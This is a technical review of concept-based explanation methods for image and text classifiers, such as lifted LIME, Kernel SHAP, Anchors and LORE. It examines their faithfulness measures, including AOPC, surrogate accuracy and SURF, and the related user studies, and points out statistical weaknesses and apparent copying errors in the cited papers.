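A counterfactual with few changes may describe an input that never occurs. *CEL* (2026) compared 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best on every quality. Two of the methods whose counterfactuals were closest to the original sometimes produced inputs unlike any in the data. LORE's preference for few changes carries a similar risk. For a film review, the smallest set of changes might remove "the film has an ending worth watching" but keep "the ending is moving". The renderer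 still has to produce a text for this vector, and the rule then depends on the black box's label for a text that no reviewer would write.

Conversely, a change can make sense to people but have no effect on the classifier. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to edit one concept at a time until a black box changes its label. In one example, a classifier decides from a street scene whether a driver should stop or go. The method removes the only car in the way, so a person would now choose "go". A convolutional network still predicts "stop", and its prediction changes only after many more edits have heavily altered the picture. A large vision-language model changes its prediction as soon as people change their answer. Spanos and colleagues regard the convolutional network's final picture as an adversarial example, an input that fools the network without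 a good reason for the new label. A rule fitted to such pictures could have high precision and still give a misleading account of what the network uses.

Some counterfactuals change an image or a table in ways that are impossible in life. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate LORE with COMPAS, a dataset of risk assessments of criminal defendants. In their example, a person aged 39 or under who is African-American and has reoffended is classified as high risk. One counterfactual changes the person's age to over 40, and another changes their race to Native American. The person could not act on either, but for an auditor the change of race is the most important part of the explanation, because it suggests that the system treats otherwise similar people differently.

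## How faithful the explanations are

Liu and colleagues report in both versions of their work that lifting makes all four methods more faithful. The strength of that evidence depends on what each measure counts and which changed inputs it uses.

### Deleting the most important units

A common test of an attribution is to delete the units with the highest scores and see how far the model's output falls. If the scores are right, the first few deletions should do most of the damage. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer y for the input x, and let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the same input without its k% most important units. Liu and colleagues compute

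AOPCₖ = average over all test inputs of [p(y|x) − p(y|x⁽ᵏ⁾)].

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The program repeats the calculation for values of k from 0 to 100 and averages the results. A higher average indicates a more faithful explanation. Liu and colleagues delete only units with positive scores, because removing a unit that counts against the answer should raise the probability.

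In the invented truck photograph, every set of scores ranked the truck first, the house second and the grass third. Deleting the three in that order lowers the probability of "pickup" from 0.90 to 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.05. The drops from 0.90 are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, which average 0.783. Deleting them in the reverse order gives an average drop of 0.467.

A random ranking would have an average AOPC of 0.611, which is 78% of the best possible score. Much of the score therefore comes from the photograph and the classifier rather than from the explanation. The score also can't exceed the probability that the model started with, so an AOPC of 0.35 may reflect a better explanation than 0.50 if the model started with a lower probability.

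A second measure is the share of inputs that keep their original label after the same deletions, and lower is better. It needs only labels, so it works for models that return no probabilities, such as Llama 3.1 in the 2024 experiments. The lowest score that a good explanation can reach depends on the number of labels. An image classifier with 1,000 labels will rarely choose the original one by chance, but a sentiment classifier with two labels may keep the original for about half of the reviews even after all opinion has been deleted.

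### Predicting the model's answers nearby

The third measure treats the explanation as a surrogate for the black box. If g is the surrogate, f is the black box and z is a changed input from the neighbourhood, then

surrogate accuracy = P(f(z) = g(z)).

For images, Liu and colleagues simplify the surrogate's task to predicting whether the classifier will give z the same label as the original picture. Unlike AOPC, this measure can reveal a wrong prediction about a combination of concepts. Kernel SHAP's scores wrongly predict "pickup" for the truck alone, giving 0.642 where the classifier gives 0.40. The surrogate is right about the other seven pictures, so its accuracy is 87.5% if all eight are equally likely.

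That figure changes with the neighbourhood, as the next table shows. The middle row is for Kernel SHAP's scores with each one assigned to the wrong object (0.592 to the house, 0.142 to the grass and 0.117 to the truck). The last row is for a baseline that always predicts the more common answer.

| Way of predicting the label | Each object present in 50% of pictures | Each object present in 90% of pictures |
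|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP's scores | 87.5% | 99.1% |
| The same scores on the wrong objects | 62.5% | 82.9% |
| Always the more common answer | 62.5% | 89.1% |

In the second neighbourhood, an explanation with every score in the wrong place reaches 83% accuracy, while always guessing the same answer, with no explanation, reaches 89%. A surrogate's accuracy is hard to judge without the accuracy of that constant guess on the same inputs.

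### The gains over the original methods

For UnCLE, Liu and colleagues tested text classifiers based on DeepSeek-V3 and BERT, using film reviews and news articles. They tested YOLOv8, a Vision Transformer and ResNet-50 on images from ImageNet, Caltech-101 and CUB, which contains only birds, and Qwen2.5-VL on questions about images. The original and lifted versions of each method had the same settings. The ConLUX experiments covered fewer models and datasets, so the two columns below come from different tests.

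| Average gain from lifting | ConLUX, 2024 | UnCLE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of Anchors | 9.0 points | 11.2 points |
| Coverage of LORE | 10.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Precision of Anchors | 11.9 points | 13.0 points |
| Precision of LORE | 8.7 points | 10.6 points |
| AOPC of LIME | 0.122 | 0.164 |
| AOPC of Kernel SHAP | 0.145 | 0.151 |

Every average improved, and in the 2024 experiments so did every combination of method and model. The share of predictions that stayed the same after deletion also fell in those experiments, by 21.6 percentage points for LIME and 22.8 for Kernel SHAP. Liu and colleagues ran paired t-tests on those results, and every p-value was below 0.01. Differences this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance in which reviews and photographs they picked, but a significance test can't show what caused them.

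The 2024 averages combine very different results for text and images. Lifting raised the coverage of Anchors from 4.9% to 22.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 5.3% to 24.4% for BERT, but by only 2.3 to 3.6 points for the three image classifiers. Coverage mostly reflects the length of a rule, so the gain for text seems to come from replacing rules of four or more words with rules of about two concepts. Shorter rules are an improvement, but their length doesn't show whether the concepts match anything the classifier uses.

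The 149.93% improvement in LORE's fidelity reported in the 2024 paper's introduction also comes from these results. Averaging the percentage changes in coverage and precision over the five models gives almost exactly this figure. Nearly all of the improvement is in coverage on the two text models, where LORE's rules originally applied to only 2.3% and 3.2% of samples. For the three image models alone, the same calculation gives about 16%.

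Precision has a different weakness, because Liu and colleagues measure it on samples from each method's own neighbourhood. They test the original Anchors on reviews with masked words and the lifted version on fluent sentences written by a language model. The increase from 78.2% to 91.0% for BERT in 2024 therefore compares scores on two different sets of texts. BERT's answers may well be steadier on fluent sentences, whatever rule the sentences satisfy. Precision would then rise even if the lifted rule captured no more of BERT's behaviour than the original one.

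Asking the same questions of both rules on the same texts, written by neither method, would remove this difference. The texts could be edits made by people. Word rules would need some care, since an edit might express the same idea without the word in the rule.

### Removing an object removes more of the picture

AOPC has a similar problem with images, because k is a percentage of units, not pixels. Suppose a photograph has ten concepts, one of which is a truck that fills 40% of the picture. A program could also cut the photograph into fifty equal superpixels, twenty of them on the truck. Deleting the top 10% of concepts removes the whole truck, while deleting the top 10% of superpixels removes five superpixels, or a quarter of the truck. The predicted probability will likely fall further in the first case, even if both explanations rank their units perfectly.

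Liu and colleagues describe no control for the area removed, so part of the gain of 0.164 for LIME and 0.151 for Kernel SHAP may come from larger deletions. Plotting the probability against the share of pixels removed would show how the two versions compare when the same area is removed. Subtracting the AOPC of a random ranking of the same units would also help. In the truck example, this would leave 0.783 − 0.611 = 0.172 for the correct ranking. If lifting mainly produces bigger units, the random ranking's score should rise almost as much as the explanation's.

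For text, the original LIME masks words in the review, whereas a lifted method has to generate a new text without the deleted concepts. If this text is a single sentence of 5 to 20 words, it can lower a classifier's confidence just because it contains less evidence than a 200-word review. To separate the effect of length from the effect of deleting concepts, a program could first generate a version of the review with every concept kept, then measure the drop in confidence from that version instead of from the original.

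Comparisons among methods that all use SAM's masks largely avoid the problem with area. The 2026 paper's appendix includes one such comparison, which uses deletion tests on lifted Kernel SHAP, EAC and ConceptLIME. For YOLOv8 on ImageNet, the AOPC was 0.529 for EAC, 0.511 for ConceptLIME and 0.621 for lifted Kernel SHAP. UnCLE keeps EAC's extraction settings, so its lead over EAC can't come from outlining larger objects. Lifted Kernel SHAP led in all nine combinations of image model and dataset, and beat TBM and LACOAT in all four text settings. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.053 to 0.098.

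The difference is smaller on the second deletion measure, the share of labels that survive deletion. For images, this share was 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points lower with lifted Kernel SHAP than with the next-best method. All the methods brought it down to about 12% or less, so there was little room for improvement.

The 2026 paper reports two different AOPC values for the lifted version of Kernel SHAP on ResNet-50 and the CUB birds, although the model, dataset, method and measure are nominally the same. The value is 0.567 in the comparison with plain Kernel SHAP and 0.391 in the comparison with EAC. Either some setting differed between the two tests or one of the numbers is wrong. The difference of 0.176 is larger than any of the leads over rival concept-based methods.

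### Equal running time

Lifted methods are slower because they generate new content, and a user could instead use the extra time to draw more samples with the original method. Liu and colleagues therefore also compare the methods at equal running time. In their image timings, lifted LIME needs 12.31 seconds for 1,000 samples, while plain LIME could draw about 5,200 in the same time.

Comparing the methods at equal running time is fairer than comparing them at equal numbers of samples, especially for fifty superpixels, where 1,000 samples cover a tiny share of the combinations. Extra samples make plain LIME's weights less random, but they can't give its units recognisable outlines or make each deletion larger. Equal running time therefore answers the objection that lifted methods simply use more computation, but it doesn't resolve the question of deleted area.

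### Combining scores with a rule

The 2024 version sets out how the unified explanation, which merges lifted LORE and lifted Kernel SHAP, predicts the label of a changed input:

1. Check whether LORE's rule covers the input.
2. If it does, predict the label that the rule gives.
3. If it doesn't, add up Kernel SHAP's scores for the concepts that are present and predict from the total.

Combining rules with scores is sensible because rules can express conditions that a sum can't, while scores yield a prediction for every input, including those that no rule covers. How much the combination helps depends on which rules it includes. For the truck photograph, LORE's factual rule covers the pictures with both the truck and the house, and its shortest counterfactual covers those without the truck. Kernel SHAP already predicts all of these correctly. The picture with only the truck falls outside both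 rules, so the program uses the scores and makes the same mistake as before, leaving accuracy at 87.5%. Accuracy reaches 100% only if the explanation also includes the longer counterfactual, in which both the house and the grass are missing.

For YOLOv8 on ImageNet, the 2026 paper gives these surrogate accuracies:

| Explanation | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|
| ConceptLIME | 81.3% |
| EAC | 82.7% |
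| Lifted Kernel SHAP | 88.1% |
| Unified explanation | 92.4% |

The unified explanation leads EAC by 9.7 points. Lifted Kernel SHAP accounts for 5.4 of them, and combining it with the other form of explanation adds 4.3. Only the 5.4-point lead is evidence of how well UnCLE finds, edits and scores concepts, because EAC also returns scores and might improve too with a rule added.

The comparison may also favour UnCLE because of the pictures each method is trained on. UnCLE's lifted version of Kernel SHAP learns from pictures in which a diffusion model has replaced the missing objects, while EAC's stand-in for the classifier learns from masked pictures. If the test pictures come from the same diffusion model, only UnCLE has been trained on the kind of picture used in the test. Testing both methods on both kinds of picture would show how much this matters.

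UnCLE's accuracy doesn't seem to depend on one particular generator. When explaining BERT on film reviews, the unified explanation reached 92.6% with DeepSeek-V3 as the generator, 91.8% with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 90.3% with a version a tenth that size. For the Vision Transformer on ImageNet, two different image generators gave 91.6% and 91.4%. A small model that runs on one graphics card therefore seems good enough for film reviews. These comparisons don't show whether the edits change only the intended concept, because an explanation can accurately predict a classifier's response to edits that all share the same side effect.

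### The same model and dataset, another score

In 2024, the unified explanation of YOLOv8 on ImageNet reached 61.3%, and EAC reached 56.6%. In 2026, the figures were 92.4% and 82.7%. Both versions used the same classifier and dataset. UnCLE's better image editor might explain some of its 31.1-point improvement, but the score for EAC, a separate method, also rose by 26.1 points.

The most likely cause is that the test itself changed. Painting something plausible over an object damages a picture less than masking it does, so more of the changed pictures may have kept their original label in 2026, which would make "same label" the right prediction more often. This effect can be large. In the truck example, raising each object's chance of being present from 50% to 90% increased the accuracy of the same Kernel SHAP scores from 87.5% to 99.1%.

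Between 2024 and 2026, EAC's score changed by more than twice the gap between EAC and UnCLE in either year, so a user cannot assume that UnCLE will reach a surrogate accuracy of 92.4% elsewhere. The ranking is more stable, since the unified explanation beat EAC on all three image classifiers in 2024 (by 3.8 to 6.2 points) and again for YOLOv8 in 2026.

The 2024 image scores are also low for a question with two possible answers. Always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time, and possibly much more often. The published comparison doesn't include this baseline, so an accuracy of 56.6% or 61.3% might be no better than always giving the same answer.

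The text scores in 2024 were higher. The unified explanation predicted Llama 3.1's labels with 94.7% accuracy and BERT's with 87.8%, compared with 89.6% and 81.4% for TBM. But TBM fits one set of weights to a whole dataset, while the unified explanation fits new scores and rules to each review. This difference alone should give the unified explanation some advantage close to that review.

### The case against deletion tests

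In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers should stop using deletion tests for concepts. They study methods that find concepts in a network's activations without human labels. Nearly every such method came with its own test. ACE greys out the concept's pixels, HU-MCD masks them, and CRAFT sets the concept to zero inside the network. Results from different tests are hard to compare.

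Kumar and Ahuja have two main objections. The first is that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without disturbing the others, because a grey patch or a zero is itself a signal to the network. The second is that the changed input or activation may be off-distribution. They cite a case in which other researchers altered a model's behaviour only on off-distribution inputs. The model still used an undesirable feature for ordinary inputs, but explanations based on changed inputs no longer revealed it.

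Their alternative is to leave the input as it is and check whether the explanation can reproduce the network's output. This requires a surrogate that turns concepts and importance scores into an answer. They set three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation that a reader has to do mentally.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores.
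- The test should count errors on all labels, not only on the predicted one.

The last requirement matters because a network's output contains more than its top answer. An explanation that predicts only the label doesn't distinguish a classifier that gives "pickup" 0.51 and "tractor" 0.49 from one that gives "pickup" 0.99.

SURF, the measure they propose, simply adds things up. If hₖ is the strength of concept k in a picture and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance for label i, the surrogate's score for that label is

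ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₖhₖ.

SURF compares these scores with the network's in two ways. It averages the absolute errors in the raw scores, and it converts both sets of scores into probabilities and computes half the sum of the absolute differences:

probability error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|.

This error ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Suppose the network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "pickup", 0.2 for "tractor" and 0.1 for "minivan", and the surrogate assigns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The error is 0.1, even though the top label and its probability match.

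### Random concepts as a test of the tests

No one knows the true faithfulness of an explanation, which makes it hard to tell whether a measure of faithfulness works. Kumar and Ahuja address this by building three explanations whose order of quality they know. The first is a perfect explanation of a ResNet-50 network fine-tuned on Caltech-101, which uses the weights of the network's last layer. For the second, they replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and for the third, they replaced the concepts as well. A working measure should give no error for the first explanation, some for the second and more for the third.

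Kumar and Ahuja compared SURF with two earlier surrogate-based measures. One comes from ICE, a method that splits activations into non-negative parts much as CRAFT does. The ICE measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the last layer on them. The other comes from ConceptSHAP, which trains a small network to do the rebuilding. Kumar and Ahuja trained that network twice, once to get the label right and once to match the raw scores. The table gives the probability error, averaged over ten runs.

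| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Random concepts and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's, trained on labels | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP's, trained on raw scores | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure did not detect the random importance scores because its surrogate never uses them. An explanation could show users meaningless numbers beside its concepts and still score as perfectly faithful. ConceptSHAP's measure did worse. With training on labels, random concepts scored as far more faithful than perfect ones, probably because a trained network can recover useful information from random directions too. In that case, the high score comes from the added network rather than the explanation.

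SURF was the only measure that passed. The test suits it, since the perfect explanation has exactly the additive form that SURF's surrogate uses, and the two random explanations are close together at 0.862 and 0.883. Still, the earlier measures' failures don't depend on this advantage.

In the same experiment, SURF's surrogate with perfect concepts but random importance scores still picked the network's top label for 97.5% of pictures, though its probability error was 0.862. Surrogate accuracy, which measures label agreement, can therefore stay almost perfect even when half of the explanation is random.

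Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven existing methods, each with five concepts per label. MCD is the basis for HU-MCD, and CDISCO finds concepts by a standard decomposition of the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents activations using a few active units from a large set.

| Method | Probability error | Same top label as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
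| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the original network. They attribute much of the error to two features of these methods. First, most methods find a label's concepts using only pictures with that label, so the concepts describe other pictures badly. Second, some methods can reproduce the output only by using a part of the activations that no concept covers and that users never see.

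SURF is a somewhat strict test of CRAFT, which measures a concept's importance by how sensitive the output is to it. These importance scores can rank concepts correctly even if readers shouldn't add them up. A poor SURF score shows that readers can't reconstruct the output by adding the scores, which matters only if the explanation is meant to be read that way.

SURF also partly reversed an earlier result. A deletion test had favoured HU-MCD over MCD, but by Kumar and Ahuja's measure this holds only when both use few concepts. With more concepts, MCD is the more faithful of the two. For several other methods, adding concepts improved the explanation little or made it worse.

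### What carries over to a black box

SURF needs the activations just before the network's last layer, so it can't run on a closed model. It also measures how strongly each concept occurs in an unchanged picture, whereas a lifted method records only that all of its concepts are present. A lifted method has to change the input to determine what a concept contributes, so Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion apply to how lifted methods work as well as to how researchers test them.

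Some of the remedies still apply. LIME and Kernel SHAP already meet the requirement for a simple surrogate that uses all the scores, because both methods predict by adding the scores. If a model returns probabilities, a tester can compare them with the surrogate's instead of checking only the label. The surrogate's prediction of 0.642 for the truck alone is off by 0.242, and this comparison would show the error even if the threshold were 0.3, which would make the predicted label correct.

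UnCLE's unified explanation meets the requirement for simplicity less well. A reader has to check a rule and, where it doesn't apply, add up perhaps ten numbers. A reader can do this with pen and paper, unlike running a small neural network, but it takes more work than reading EAC's highlighted regions. Part of UnCLE's higher accuracy comes from this added complexity.

The test with random explanations needs no access to the model's internals. A program can shuffle the scores among the concepts, as in the table for the truck photograph, and measure surrogate accuracy again. If accuracy hardly falls, the scores contributed little to it. The program can also replace the concepts, for instance by moving SAM's outlines to random places while keeping their number and size, and rerun the whole lifted method. If these meaningless shapes raised AOPC as much as real objects did, the gain would come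 from the size of the units and not their meaning. Liu and colleagues tested the concept list by removing concepts or adding a correlated one, but those tests don't separate the effect of size from that of meaning.

The risk of unnatural inputs is harder to remove, since even a good generator makes unintended changes. For text, researchers can check explanations without a generator by using the human-edited reviews that Abraham and colleagues collected.

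### Checking the concept detector on retinal images

A lifted explanation can go wrong before any scoring begins if the model that detects the concepts responds to the wrong part of the image. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests for this fault by treating the concept detector as the black box and measuring how its confidence in each concept changes when parts of the image are masked.

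The experiment used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public datasets, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The two detectors were MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, which answered a fixed prompt about the same concepts. The program cut each photograph into about seven superpixels and made 50 copies with different combinations of them blacked out.

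If a detector responds to the right evidence, its confidence should change more when more of the relevant region is missing. Mollapour and colleagues measured this across the four datasets with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41–0.62 | 0.18–0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 0.17–0.38 |

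Qwen2.5-VL's correlations were statistically significant for blood vessels in all four datasets, but not for any other concept. Three of MedSAM's twelve correlations were significant. Neither detector was reliable for every concept, so checking a detector on one concept doesn't show that it is reliable for another. The lack of significance may be partly due to the small sample of ten photographs per dataset.

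The researchers also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs, which doesn't change their medical content. They measured how much the important regions before and after the change overlapped, with 1 meaning that they were identical. With the logo added, MedSAM's overlap was only 0.25 to 0.43 for blood vessels. For the optic disc, it was 0.91 or higher in three datasets but 0.45 in the fourth. Qwen2.5-VL showed nearly the opposite pattern, with stable explanations for lesions when the date was added (0.98 or higher) and unstable ones for the optic disc under both changes (0.43 to 0.67).

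The audit also gives some evidence about simple surrogates. With one way of weighting the samples, a linear fit explained 53% of the variation in MedSAM's responses and 33% in Qwen2.5-VL's, so a weighted sum missed much of the variation even with only about seven units. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, explained 85% for MedSAM with a different weighting and 51% for Qwen2.5-VL. But people can't work through XGBoost's calculations in their heads, so by Kumar and Ahuja's standard it is a worse explanation despite fitting better. With so few units, a table of all the combinations would have needed only about 128 queries per photograph and no surrogate.

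Mollapour and colleagues also report how accurately the important regions match medically relevant ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, 22 of the accuracies for two datasets are the same to four decimal places as r² values in the separate results on surrogate fit, most of them for a different dataset. This looks like a copying error, so those accuracies can't support any conclusion.

The researchers had also planned to test Gemini, but left it out because the many altered photographs seemed to trigger the provider's restrictions on suspicious use. The same could happen to anyone who explains a closed model by sending it a thousand changed versions of one input.

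### Building the concepts into the model

There is no gap between explanation and model if the model computes its answer from the concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents an image classifier that does this. Because the classifier is a new model, it can't explain an existing black box, but it shows which questions full access to the calculation can and can't answer.

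FaCT places a sparse autoencoder inside the network, and everything after that point uses only the autoencoder's concepts. The layers are of a type called B-cos, which have no constant terms and whose output is always the input multiplied by a set of weights. The score for a label therefore splits exactly into one contribution per concept:

score = contribution₁ + contribution₂ + … + contributionₖ.

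The score for a class splits into contributions from concepts. In one photograph, for example, a concept for the colour yellow provides 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Each concept's activation splits in the same way into contributions from single pixels. On ImageNet, adding the autoencoder to B-cos networks lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points.

The sum is exact for the picture being explained, but it doesn't predict the scores of other pictures. The weights in a B-cos layer depend on the input, so removing the yellow may also change what the wheels contribute, and the score could fall by more or less than 4.3%. Kernel SHAP's scores have a similar limit.

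Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting concepts from the network in order of importance. The label's score and the network's overall accuracy fell faster than when the researchers ordered the concepts by older measures of importance. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small group of concepts contributes to every decision, whatever the picture shows. The researchers repeated the test without deleting this group, and their ordering still performed best.

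A deletion curve can be steep even when the concept doesn't explain the particular label. If the network needs a concept for every label, deleting it ruins the output, but the concept can't explain why the network labels a picture a bus rather than a lorry. A lifted method may also produce a misleadingly steep curve if covering a large area makes the classifier fail in general.

FaCT also measures whether a concept stands for the same thing in different pictures. It compares the highlighted regions using DINOv2, a separate vision network, and subtracts the score of a concept with random highlights. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, and the unmodified channels of a B-cos network scored 0.09. AOPC does not subtract a random baseline.

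Some of the concepts had no match in a dataset where people had outlined the parts of objects. One stood for ship masts, which the annotators hadn't marked, and another for the blaze on a dog's face, which is finer than the parts they had outlined. Others, such as the yellow in early layers, aren't objects. If ordinary classifiers use similar features, a list of whole objects extracted by SAM will often be too coarse to describe what the classifiers respond to, even when it predicts their labels well.

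## Whether people understand and use them better

A faithful explanation is useful only if readers can work out what it implies. Liu and colleagues claimed in the abstract of the 2024 version that lifting makes explanations easier to understand, but that version doesn't include a user study. The 2026 version does, and researchers have run user studies of several other concept-based methods.

These studies measure different things. Some ask people which explanation they prefer. Others test whether a concept is clear, for example whether people can tell it from similar concepts. Few test forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the invented truck example, a reader might like the explanation "truck", know what it refers to, and still wrongly predict that the classifier will label the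 truck "pickup" when it is shown alone.

### Which explanation people prefer

EAC's developers compared concepts directly with superpixels in 2023. They explained each of 200 photographs from ImageNet and COCO with EAC and seven other methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP on superpixels. For each photograph, three from a group of six graduate students in related fields picked the explanation they found most understandable. At least two of the three agreed on 184 photographs, and they chose EAC for 137 of these, Kernel SHAP for 8 and LIME for 3.

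The margin is very large, even for such a small group. But the students judged only how understandable the explanations looked, and nobody tested whether they could predict anything from them. In one of the published examples, EAC shows a whole train, while the other methods show fragments of the picture or all of it. Students would probably rate the whole train as easiest to understand even if the classifier relied mainly on the rails.

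### Whether people recognise the concept

Grobrügge and colleagues tested the clarity of HU-MCD's concepts with 41 people recruited online. Each participant saw a picture with one region highlighted, next to five groups of example regions, each showing a different concept from the same class. They had to pick the group the highlighted region belonged to. Each participant did this for fifteen pictures, five for each of three methods. Elisha and colleagues used nearly the same task to test ConEx with 58 people.

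| Concepts from | Correct matches, HU-MCD study | Correct matches, ConEx study |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own method | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 34.3% |

Random guessing among the five groups would be right 20% of the time. The new methods, HU-MCD (70.2%) and ConEx (72.1%), both did far better than that and clearly better than the older ones. ACE's score differs by almost 16 points between the studies, perhaps because they used different classes of pictures, so we can't tell from these scores which of the two new methods is clearer.

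The HU-MCD study comes close to comparing objects with superpixels, because ACE builds its concepts from superpixels and HU-MCD builds its concepts from SAM's segments. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts to SAM, which learned from outlines that people drew. That is plausible, but SAM may not be the only cause, because HU-MCD also processes and groups the segments differently.

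Participants also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. They recognised 67% of HU-MCD's concepts, 50% of MCD's and 46% of ACE's. When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only concepts that a participant described differently from the others in the same question, the figures fell to 61%, 38% and 38%. MCD's figure fell the most because many of its concepts for a class looked alike. A user can recognise each of five concepts that look like "fur" without knowing how they differ.

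The significance tests in the ConEx study look doubtful. Elisha and colleagues report twelve p-values for differences between pairs of methods, and all twelve are close to the corresponding values in the HU-MCD study. For the difference in correct matches between ACE and MCD, the two p-values are 0.028 and 0.029, even though the difference in the ConEx study is twice as large and comes from more people. A larger difference among more people would normally produce a much smaller p-value. The percentages may still be right.

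Neither study asked participants what the classifier would do. A person could match every region correctly even if none of the concepts affected the classifier's output.

### How many concepts people can use

In studies with people, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023, *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*) found that explanations become much less useful in practice when they use more than 32 concepts, and the limit may be lower. Most concept-based methods at the time used hundreds or even thousands. The researchers also found that explanations of the same model changed greatly depending on which labelled dataset supplied the concepts.

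Later methods usually show people far fewer than 32 concepts. ConLUX lists ten for a film review. ConEx has thousands for ImageNet, but its user study drew only on the ten most influential for each class. The limit of 32 doesn't show whether ten concepts are easier to use than three, or whether ten topics described in full sentences are as easy to use as ten outlined objects. For photographs, ConLUX and UnCLE also don't depend on a labelled dataset, because they use SAM.

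### Predicting the output of a text classifier

Sun and colleagues tested clarity and prediction for ECO-Concept, the text classifier that learns its own concepts. To test clarity, they showed 42 people recruited online sets of four highlighted texts, three of which illustrated the same concept, and asked them to pick the odd one out. On film reviews, people chose correctly 90% of the time with ECO-Concept's concepts, 83% with Cockatiel's, 68% with ProtoTEx's and 63% with Concept-Shap's. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

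In the prediction task, 24 people worked with 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. They first classified each text without help. Then they saw one method's explanation of the model's output for that text, predicted the output and rated their confidence. The table shows the beer review results for both this task and the odd-one-out task.

| Explanation | Odd one out found | Output predicted correctly | Average confidence rating |
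|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.8% | 4.52 |
| Concept-Shap | 48.3% | 83.3% | 4.22 |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% | 4.28 |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% | 4.13 |
| ECO-Concept | 75.0% | 98.3% | 4.45 |

With ECO-Concept's explanations, participants predicted the output almost perfectly. On news articles, their accuracy rose from 70.8% without an explanation to 86.7% with ECO-Concept and 83.3% with Cockatiel. Three people answered each question, giving about sixty answers per method, so ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel was one answer for beer reviews and two for news.

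People apparently didn't need clear concepts to predict a model's output. With ProtoTEx's concepts for beer reviews, people found the odd one out only half the time, and a language model rated just 20% of those concepts as clear. Yet participants predicted the output correctly 95% of the time with ProtoTEx's explanations.

One possible reason is that the explanations gave away the answer. They showed how much each concept contributed to each class, and participants predicted the output for the same text being explained. Someone who sees that most contributions favour "positive" can answer "positive" without understanding any of the concepts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a similar 2020 warning by Hase and colleagues that explanations written in ordinary language can leak the label when people or models use them to predict it. Asking about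 a new or edited text would reduce the problem, because participants would have to apply the explanation instead of finding the answer in it.

The comparison with no explanation is also imperfect. Participants always classified the text themselves before predicting the model's output, so they had already read it once. Some of the improvement may come from the second reading or the change of question.

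Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether an explanation improved their accuracy. On beer reviews, they were most confident and least accurate without an explanation. Cockatiel's explanations raised accuracy by 16 points but lowered the confidence rating by 0.39. Sun and colleagues interpret such drops in confidence as a sign that confusing explanations reduce trust.

All the explanations in this experiment used concepts, so the study can't show whether people would have predicted as well from the highlighted words that LIME provides, which also indicate a class.

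### UnCLE's questionnaire

Liu and colleagues avoided the leak by asking about changed pictures. They drew on the Anchors paper's measure of human precision and on Hase and Bansal's 2020 study, which tested which explanations help users predict a model's behaviour.

The participants were 18 graduate students from the computer science school of the researchers' university. They had experience with machine learning but no expertise in explaining models. Before the study, each candidate saw an invented, deliberately counter-intuitive explanation and predicted the model's output for ten changed pictures. Liu and colleagues kept only the candidates who followed the explanation.

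The questionnaire had two tasks with ten tests each. A test went as follows:

1. The student saw an ImageNet photograph and the label that YOLOv8 gave it, such as "space shuttle".
2. The student saw one explanation. It came either from EAC, which gives each region a score, or from a lifted rule method.
3. The student saw five versions of the photograph with different concepts changed, and answered yes or no for each one.

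In the first task, the rule came from lifted Anchors and the question was whether the model would still give the same label. In the second, the rule came from lifted LORE and the question was whether the label would change.

| Task | Explanation | Answers that were "yes" | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label? | EAC | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| Same label? | Lifted Anchors | 60.0% | 72.0% |
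| Different label? | EAC | 29.3% | 82.8% |
| Different label? | Lifted LORE | 36.1% | 97.0% |

Students given the rules said "yes" more often, and their "yes" answers were more often right. This result is more convincing for LORE than for Anchors. Each task produced 900 answers, or about 450 per explanation method if the random assignment split them evenly. Students would then have made about 5 mistakes in 162 "yes" answers with LORE and about 23 in 132 with EAC. The difference for Anchors is only about twice its standard error, even if every answer is treated as independent. But each student gave fifty answers per task, all about the same ten photographs, so chance could explain more of the difference than this calculation suggests. Liu and colleagues report no significance test for the questionnaire.

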